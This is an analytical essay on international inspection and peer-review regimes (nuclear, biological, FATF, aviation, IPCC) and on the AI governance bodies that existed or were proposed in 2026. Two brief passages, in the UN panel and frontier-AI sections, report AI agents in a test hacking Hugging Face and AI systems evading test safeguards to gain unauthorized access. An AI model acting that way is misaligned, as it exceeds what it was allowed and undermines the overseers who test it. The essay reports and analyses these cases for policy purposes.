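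The **Biological Weapons Convention**, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A small support unit organizes meetings and collects the reports that members submit voluntarily. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. Western governments learned of its scale from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

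Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention ended in 2001 when the United States withdrew its support. American officials doubted that inspectors would catch a violator and feared that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Both fears have a basis in the technology, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a government can regrow a destroyed stock from a vial. Members can still take a complaint to the Security Council, but only Russia has done so, when it asked in 2022 for an inquiry into laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with it.

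The largest violation occurred under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. This fits the theory that inspections deter violations. But biological weapons would be the hardest of the three to verify even with a large inspectorate, and that difficulty is one reason states never created an inspectorate.

### What inspectors found and what others told them

Discoveries of secret arms activity have usually come from inspectors' work combined with intelligence from governments, defectors or exiles.

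| Case | What others supplied | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme, 1991 | A defector's account and American satellite images | Enrichment equipment on the back of trucks, then documents on weapons design |
| North Korea's plutonium, 1992–93 | American satellite images of concealed waste sites | Samples that contradicted the government's account of its past production |
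| Iraq's biological programme, 1995 | Information on purchases, and later a senior defector | Imports of growth medium far beyond what hospitals could use |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, 2002–03 | An exile group's announcement | Particles of enriched uranium |
| Syria's reactor, 2007–08 | Israeli and American intelligence, shared after Israel had bombed the site | Particles of processed uranium |
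| Iran's undeclared sites, 2018–20 | Documents that Israeli agents took from a warehouse in Tehran | Traces of uranium at several places |

In most of these cases, outsiders told inspectors where to look, and the inspectors supplied evidence that other governments could accept. North Korea is the main exception, because the IAEA's own laboratory work first showed that the government's account was false. When the IAEA then asked to see the waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

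The Iraqi biological case is harder to classify. Coe and Vaynman credit the discovery of Iraq's hidden programmes to the chance defection of Saddam's son-in-law in August 1995. But Iraq had already admitted in July that it had produced biological agents, after UN inspectors confronted it with the unexplained imports. The defection then led Iraq to disclose much more, including that it had put the agents into weapons.

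Dependence on intelligence also creates risks, because a government can be wrong or pass on tips that suit its own policy. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the IAEA examined documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and told the Security Council that they were forgeries. According to Coe and Vaynman, the American belief that Iraq's programmes were continuing was based almost entirely on presumption, because analysts knew Iraq was good at hiding things and did not expect to see direct evidence. The inspectors were closer to the truth, but their findings did not prevent the invasion.

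### Has the NPT reduced weapons programmes?

Supporters start from the small number of nuclear states. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. The record is impressive, but it counts North Korea's bomb as built outside the treaty, even though North Korea separated some of the plutonium while it was still a member.

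Statistical studies differ on whether NPT members are less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 of these studies in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Six found that members were less likely to do so, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

All of them face the selection problem in a severe form. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* illustrates it with three kinds of member. Some governments never wanted the bomb and joined for access to civilian technology. Others wanted it but joined under pressure from allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then stood in their way. In others, a new leader with nuclear ambitions inherited the commitment and found that leaving would be too conspicuous. The treaty restrains only the last two kinds, but every government has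 reason to claim it never wanted the bomb.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to reduce the problem by matching members with non-members that had similar traits and a similar estimated chance of ratifying. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members. If the treaty caused the whole difference, membership would cut the risk by more than four-fifths.

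Matching leaves unmeasured differences between countries, as it did in the studies of the IMF's Article VIII. The most important one here is a hidden wish for nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS accepts this and calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the treaty's effect may be impossible to identify with such data. Few countries have ever pursued nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

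Even a correct estimate would not measure the effect of inspection alone, because NPT membership also brings technical help, pressure from allies and a public promise that is awkward to break. During the treaty's first two decades, inspectors seldom looked beyond declared sites, so any restraint the treaty produced in those years did not come from powers to search for hidden plants.

The effect may also differ by stage of a weapons programme. A study summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative modelled the start, success and abandonment of programmes separately, and found that the non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting one but makes states that already have one less likely to give it up. Selection could explain part of this too, since governments that persist despite outside pressure are presumably the most determined.

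### Iran since June 2025

Iran has been the hardest recent test of the IAEA's powers. The Agency's inspectors had sought for years an explanation for uranium traces they had detected at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, while Iran says its nuclear work has always been peaceful. In June 2025 the Agency's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated with the investigation.

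Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States joined in. Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Iran cited safety concerns and the Agency's failure to condemn the strikes (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

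Inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since. They also cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Under the Agency's guidelines, they should verify this material every month. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, has said that it could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Agency still did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had told the Agency about the plant shortly before the 2025 war, and inspectors were due there on the day the strikes began.

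For a short time in 2026, inspectors seemed likely to regain access. A second war began on 28 February, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending it. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. A Board resolution earlier that month had demanded access and information about the uranium, but Iran rejected it as political, according to Press TV's *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative* (2026). In the end, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, in September.

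On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) cites the unexplained uranium traces as the reason. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) puts more weight on Iran's refusal of access since the bombing. Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral but could not stop it, because the Board decides by majority. However, Russia and China can each veto any action the Council might take.

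Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a related US proposal to extend the mandate of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that eleven members of the Council voted in favour. After the Board's referral in 2006, by contrast, the Council had ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. The inspectors' evidence was no weaker in 2026, but the great powers no longer agreed on how to respond to it.

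Two governments bombed Iran, so the punishment meant to deter violations was severe. But the strikes also ended most of the inspection. Before June 2025, the Agency could check how much enriched uranium Iran held at its declared sites. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in a joint statement that the Agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Continuity of knowledge means an unbroken record from seals, cameras and measurements. Once it breaks, inspectors have to rebuild the accounts and may never be sure that nothing is missing.

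The strikes also gave Iran a better reason to keep inspectors out. In November it told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and demanded that the Agency's findings stay confidential. A report on what survived the bombing could serve as a list of targets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. A government hiding enriched uranium for a weapon would also refuse access, and might give the same reasons. Iran's foreign ministry also blames the attacks for the alleged non-compliance, but the Board's original finding came before the first strike.

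At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He has said that no technical obstacle prevents it, but Iran's ambassador to the Agency says inspectors cannot safely enter the bombed sites. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, so the inspectors' return depends largely on talks between Iran and the United States.

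## Peer review, audits, blacklists and scientific panels

Some IOs get governments to change their laws without inspectors or a binding treaty. They review what governments do, publish the results and rely on others to react. The best-studied example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members and no legal power to punish anyone. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, put its staff at 65.

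### How a country gets onto the list

The G7 governments created FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and a year later it published 40 recommendations for national laws and banking rules. After the September 2001 attacks, its members expanded its work to cover terrorist financing, and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction. One recommendation calls on governments to make banks check who their customers are and look more closely at risky ones. The members of nine regional bodies have promised to apply the same standards, which now cover more than 200 countries and territories. Most of these have no vote on the standards.

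Each country goes through a "mutual evaluation" roughly every ten years. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026) describes the steps. A team of about five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing, studies the country's rules and then spends about ten working days there. The team then takes at least 27 weeks to finish its report and go through it with the government, after which a plenary of all members settles the final text. The report grades the country on each recommendation and, since a revision in 2013, on eleven tests of whether the system works in practice.

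A country with too many failing grades automatically becomes a candidate for public listing, though it gets time to improve first. If it makes too little progress, it goes on the "grey list". Three times a year, FATF updates this list and the reforms each country must complete to get off it. The "black list" is for governments that don't cooperate. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the black list still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, while Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco had just left the grey list. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq had joined the grey list in June, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026).

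Because the grades come first, members are less able to protect friendly countries. At least 18 official allies of the United States have been on the grey list, which in 2022 included Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Politics still matters in the hardest cases. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put Russia on either of the lists it has used since 2010.

### Why banks react

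Grey-listing makes banks more wary of a country, even though FATF doesn't tell them to stop dealing with it. National regulators fine banks that let suspicious money through, and Standard Chartered alone had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks therefore want a simple way to tell which customers are risky, and a public list of countries is easy to build into a screening system. Payments to and from a listed country then take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks leave. Local banks and firms that handle migrants' remittances lose business, so they press their own government to pass the reforms.

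Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this market enforcement. She tested it on laws that criminalize terrorist financing. About 20 countries had strong laws of this kind in 2009, eight years after FATF began to recommend them. FATF started the present lists in 2010, and by about 2015 more than 100 countries had such laws.

Morse also reported a comparison of listed and unlisted countries in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center on her 2022 book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*. After 60 months on the list, a country was almost certain to have adopted a strong law, compared with a chance of about 25 percent for an unlisted country over the same time. Overall, listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one, and those that depended most on cross-border banking moved fastest.

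The selection problem is less serious here than in most studies of treaties, because keen governments sign treaties first, whereas FATF lists governments that lag behind. In 2009, none of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about a fifth of those it never listed. The listed countries still overtook the others, including Germany and Brazil, which were slow to act. However, FATF made this kind of law a condition for leaving the list, so Morse measured the change that listed governments had most reason to make.

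### Is the penalty real?

The evidence that banks withdraw money is more disputed. Morse used quarterly data on international bank lending from 2010 to 2015 and estimated a coefficient of –0.157 for listing on the logarithm of lending. This means lending to a country was about 14.5 percent lower while it was on the list.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned this result. In the version they published in 2024, they showed that missing data on inflation, debt and other controls had cut Morse's sample from 47 listed countries to 10. When they dropped the controls and used all the countries, observations rose from 656 to 2,680 and the effect shrank to 2 or 3 percent, which could easily be due to chance. They also found no sign that listing reduced foreign direct investment, portfolio inflows or World Bank aid.

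They suggest that banks have better information than the list provides. Banks consult dozens of official lists, many of which conflict, and buy risk profiles of individual clients from specialist firms. In this account, governments comply because they *believe* that listing will hurt them. One official compared the prospect of being listed to "a gun to the head".

Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, reach the opposite conclusion with data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They find that listing reduces inflows of money by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Inflows drop at the date of publication, on top of any decline during the evaluation. Outflows change less. Earlier research on payment messages between banks found the same pattern, with 7 to 10 percent fewer payments into listed countries and no consistent change in payments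 out of them.

The newer study makes it more likely that listing has some real financial cost, especially since Lagarda and Verastegui find the losses mainly in emerging and developing economies, which an average across all countries could hide. But their data leave out cryptocurrency and informal transfers, so some of the missing money may have arrived through those channels. If governments comply mainly out of a mistaken fear of financial losses, a new body modeled on FATF could not count on the same reaction, and FATF could lose influence as governments learned the true cost.

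### Laws that governments seldom use

A law against financing terrorism is useful only if prosecutors apply it. A 2025 FATF report, cited in Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*, found major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting terrorist financing in nearly 70 percent of the countries FATF had assessed. Similarly, *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of states meet the standard for making money laundering a crime, but checks on bank customers are weak even in wealthy countries. When Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman approached banks around the world as fictitious customers with suspicious profiles, compliance was low, and banks in the leading financial powers were among the worst.

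The reviews were partly at fault. The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) concluded that evaluators had looked almost entirely at whether countries had the right rules and programmes, and that FATF had never shown that following its standards reduces crime. The eleven tests of effectiveness are meant to correct this, and they carry more weight in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025.

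*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny 2025) provides the best evidence on what the reviews achieve. FATF fixes the order of evaluations years ahead, mostly according to when it last reviewed each country, so the timing has little to do with current events there. The researchers could therefore compare countries under review with countries awaiting review. More than 85 percent of the improvement in compliance came during the three years of review and follow-up, and the rest came during the seven or so years between reviews.

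Recorded cases of money laundering rose by 31 percent in reviewed countries relative to the others. This may be because police caught more launderers, or because officials wanted more cases to show the reviewers. Drug trafficking, human trafficking and fraud did not change measurably in the four years after a report. Fracassi and colleagues warn that crime data are poor and four years may be too short, so the lack of change doesn't prove that the standards fail. FATF has changed what governments put into law, but its effect on crime remains unknown.

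### What listing costs poorer countries

Lagarda and Verastegui find that countries recover only 40 to 70 percent of their lost inflows after leaving the grey list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. Morse described Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge more. In rare cases, as in Vanuatu and Nauru, no foreign bank would do business for a time. She attributed the decline partly to money-laundering rules and partly to other causes, such as stricter bank regulation after the financial crisis.

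Grey-listing can also disrupt aid. Just Security reports that donors and banks sometimes treat a whole grey-listed country as high-risk and suddenly slow or stop payments, including money for civic groups.

In 2025 all but three of the listed countries were in the Global South, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. Afronomicslaw (2024) points out that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan have escaped listing although they are among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy. One reason may be that FATF grades a country's safeguards rather than how much dirty money passes through it. A large financial centre with good laws can handle far more dirty money than a poor country with bad ones. The poor country may also have more urgent uses for its few trained officials, and it probably had no part in writing the rules.

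### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, also reviews governments, but other governments impose the penalty. ICAO sets safety standards under a 1944 treaty, and each state supervises its own airlines. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking whether foreign governments supervised their airlines to ICAO's standards. If a government fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States, and US airlines cannot sell seats on the foreign carriers' flights under a shared flight number.

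ICAO began its own compulsory audits in 1999. Its auditors go through several hundred questions about a country's aviation laws, inspectors and licensing, and calculate the share answered satisfactorily. ICAO released little of this information at first, but in 2006 its members agreed to publish the results. The same year, the European Union began to list airlines that may not fly there. The list includes every airline from some countries.

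Thailand shows how audits and flight restrictions work together. In 2015 ICAO's auditors found that the Thai regulator had not properly checked airlines before licensing them. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, ICAO published a formal warning, and the FAA downgraded the country. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, but the FAA, which has the power to restrict flights, made its own judgment of when Thailand was ready and did not restore the top rating until 2025.

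It is much harder to show that audits have made flying safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculate that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 7.9 million in 2008–17. The decline began long before the audits, and better aircraft, navigation and training all contributed. Countries with high audit scores tend to have fewer accidents, but they also tend to be richer. Restrictions often follow an unusual run of crashes, after which the number of crashes would probably fall anyway.

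Indonesia's experience shows the limits of the scores. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 after several accidents. Indonesia's ICAO score later rose from about 45 percent to about 80 percent, and the EU lifted the last of the bans in June 2018. Four months later a Lion Air flight crashed and killed 189 people. Investigators found maintenance failures and a design flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had certified the aircraft, so an audit of Indonesia's regulator could not have caught the design flaw.

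### Does reputation work by itself?

Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons have studied whether states respond to public grades even when little money is at stake. Their 2015 article *Politics by Number* examined the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and more likely still if it put them on a "watch list". This is good evidence that grades affect laws, but weaker evidence that reputation alone does, because countries in the lowest tier can lose some American aid, although presidents often waive the penalty.

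With Rush Doshi, they then studied the World Bank's *Doing Business* index, which scored each country's business regulations. The Bank published the underlying data for a few years before it began ranking countries. Governments reformed more once the rankings appeared, which suggests that the comparison itself had an effect. India made a higher rank an official goal and climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Here too, governments had a financial motive, because they hoped a better rank would attract investors.

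Lists can also affect buyers directly. Klymak (2020), in *The Trade Effects of the Information Provision About Forced and Child Labor*, found that American imports of goods fell after the US government listed them as products of child or forced labour.

The World Bank dropped its Doing Business index in 2021. Investigators it had hired found that staff had changed data in China's favor, under pressure from the Bank's leadership, while the Bank was asking its members for more capital. A rating that governments care about gives them a reason to interfere with the staff who produce it. Those staff need protection, which is harder to provide when the organization is asking the same governments for money.

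None of these studies completely isolates the effect of reputation. In all of them, someone outside the rating body could impose consequences for a bad grade and had a reason to do so. Banks fear fines, and aviation authorities are accountable for the safety of passengers at their own airports. A body should expect much less effect from publishing grades that nobody has a reason to use.

### When governments listen to scientists

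Scientific panels usually describe a problem without grading anyone. *Global Environmental Assessments*, a 2006 book edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, compared cases in which scientific assessments influenced decisions with cases in which they did not. It concluded that an assessment has influence when its users see it as relevant to a choice they face, scientifically credible, and legitimate, meaning that the process was fair and considered their concerns. Users can disagree about whether a report has these qualities. Efforts to improve one quality can also damage another. For example, if officials help write a report to make it more relevant, readers may suspect political bias.

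In European talks on acid rain, for example, negotiators used a computer model to set different targets for different countries in a 1994 agreement. Researchers built the model at an institute in Austria founded by countries from both sides of the Cold War. It simulated how sulphur travelled across the continent and estimated what each country's cuts would cost and which forests and lakes would benefit. Governments could check the data on their own emissions.

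These conclusions come from case studies, so they are less certain than they may sound. Governments have good reason to call the science credible once they have decided to act, and they can always find fault with the process if they want to delay. The three qualities are probably necessary for wide influence, but they don't show how much influence a panel will have when action is expensive.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which many supporters of a UN scientific panel on AI take as a model, has faced that difficulty since 1988. It does no research of its own. Hundreds of unpaid scientists review the published literature, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. Approving the summary this way makes it awkward for governments to reject the findings later, but it also lets them remove what they dislike. In 2014, delegates cut figures showing emissions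 by country group from the summary of a report on reducing emissions.

The IPCC has had most influence when governments were about to make a decision. Its first report, in 1990, informed the negotiation of the UN climate convention two years later. In 2015 governments asked it to study how to limit warming to 1.5 °C, and it reported in 2018 that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050. Many governments then adopted targets close to that date. But at the climate talks that followed the report, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused even to "welcome" it, and in January 2026 the United States included the IPCC in a list of bodies to leave. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990.

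The Montreal Protocol's expert panels advise a meeting of governments that can tighten binding limits. The IPCC has no such body to report to, and its rules forbid it to recommend policies. Others have sometimes turned its findings into binding limits. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, a figure the judges drew from the IPCC's work. Emissions fell by about that much, partly because of the pandemic. The court could give the order because a campaign group, Urgenda, had sued and Dutch law allowed judges to enforce the government's duty to protect its citizens.

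## The international AI bodies that exist or have been proposed

The UN has had a scientific panel on AI since August 2025, with rules much like the IPCC's. Governments have also created a forum for debating AI policy, an organization based in Shanghai, a network of institutes that test AI models, and a treaty on AI and human rights. Only the Shanghai organization is a new IO. The panel and the forum belong to the UN, the network has no founding treaty, and the Council of Europe, a much older human rights organization, provides the staff for the treaty.

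### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2024 all 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of promises to cooperate on technology. The General Assembly then set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026).

The Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 experts, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Their mandate covers the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in every field except military use. Guterres described the aim as replacing hype and fear with shared evidence, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*.

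Each year the panel summarizes existing research in a report that, like the IPCC's, may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments don't approve the report line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries. UN staff support the panel using existing resources and any voluntary contributions. The panel has no right to see a company's unpublished test results or to examine a model, so it depends on what companies and researchers publish or choose to share.

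The panel has still reached strong conclusions. In June 2026 it warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users, and that it was developing faster than governments could adapt (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026)). In September it said that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Over the summer, AI agents in a test run by OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026)). A November brief dealt with a less dramatic problem, that models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

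The panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue, which is open to all UN members as well as companies, academics and civil society. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). But GDN Online reported that the session was not meant to produce a treaty. No government has to act on what it hears there.

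The Assembly can strengthen both bodies when it reviews them in 2027 or 2028. Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate their creation as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the review was the only scheduled opportunity to give them a larger role in developing norms. He added that any member could propose a new resolution sooner.

Other parts of the UN work on AI too. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, launched an AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. Its more than 40 founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI, a network for building countries' skills, a child safety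 pledge and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects at the Geneva session. They consider the UN a leading force in AI governance, but their organization campaigned for a panel of this kind and has reason to rate its creation highly.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. No country had formally announced its membership before that day.

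China describes WAICO's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI. That wording is broad enough to cover training courses, technical standards or, in principle, the supervision of companies. The headquarters will be in Shanghai. WAICO was less than five months old in December 2026, so it is too early to tell how independent its staff will be in practice or how reliably its members will pay.

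Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some standing with the UN. The next day he told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies" (UN News, 2026), a remark that could apply equally to WAICO's founders and their rivals.

### The institutes that test models

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments said the institutes would share good practice and test data, and work toward compatible methods (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*). That November, ten members formed a network: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and several institutes have dropped "safety" from their names.

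The network has no treaty and no governing body that could bind its members. Each government pays for its own institute, and the institutes' staff do the joint work. Some of these staff test advanced models directly, in a few cases before release, which is the network's great advantage over the UN panel.

They can usually do so only because companies agree. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order in June directed US agencies to design a framework for contact between developers and the government before a model is released. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*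 (2026) describes the framework as voluntary.

In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, and only the companies invited to take part would know the details (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There may be good security reasons to keep some tests secret, since a developer or attacker who knows a test can prepare for it. But without seeing the framework, an institute in Nairobi or Tokyo cannot tell whether a model that went through the American review would have met the institute's own standards.

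If an institute finds a dangerous flaw, the network cannot make the company fix it. The EU has more power to act because its AI Act is binding law. The European Commission can demand information from companies that develop general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine companies that break the rules. These powers apply to American and Chinese developers only if they offer their models in the EU.

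### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024, was the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. States outside Europe may join, and the signatories include Britain, the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

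Parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government may either apply the treaty's rules or use other measures to achieve the same end. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out most research and development until a system is ready for use, though many worries about advanced AI concern that earlier stage.

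Each party must set up its own oversight body and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, with help from the Council of Europe's secretariat. Parties that aren't members of the Council contribute to the cost. The conference has no inspectors and cannot impose fines, so verification depends mainly on what governments report about themselves.

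### Calls for something stronger

The UN Secretary-General's advisory group on AI considered an international agency in 2024 but did not recommend one. The group thought states might later need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

By September 2026 several governments thought the time had come to consider an international AI body. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission pointed to AI systems that had evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems. Norway and Finland led the initiative. The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. A day later the total had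 reached 21 countries (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

The leaders made three requests:

- **Companies** should adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organizations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
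- **UN members** should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes agreed thresholds of capability.

The third request is only to explore creating an institution, and to "enable" verification could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors. The leaders also didn't say whether the institution would belong to the UN, who would pay for it, or how it would learn that a company had passed a threshold.

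A smaller group made more detailed commitments in Paris on 9 November. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was initially signed by the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, together with ten companies and four people from civil society groups. They committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Independent evaluators would check companies under the supervision of national authorities, so the declaration doesn't create an international inspectorate.

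Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles before entering a market. This requirement would work somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

On 23 November, Guterres called for talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" in a video address to a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, hosted by the UN and the Barbadian government. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage this alone. He wanted member states to develop it within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

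A year would be very fast for the UN. After the Global Digital Compact, the Assembly needed about eleven months to agree on how the panel and the Dialogue would work. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework. Interest among governments has grown. In the Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). These counts don't show how many of those leaders have AI companies in their countries or would accept outside oversight of them.

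The governments in Bridgetown also wanted things that have little to do with inspection. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI models. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that when a country buys access to an AI model, the terms of sale should allow it to shut off that access in an emergency.

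### The American and Chinese governments

The United States opposes international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over the technology. A year later, according to Aguirre, Trump himself told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre heads a campaign group that wants much stricter rules, but this account fits the American vote against the panel's members.

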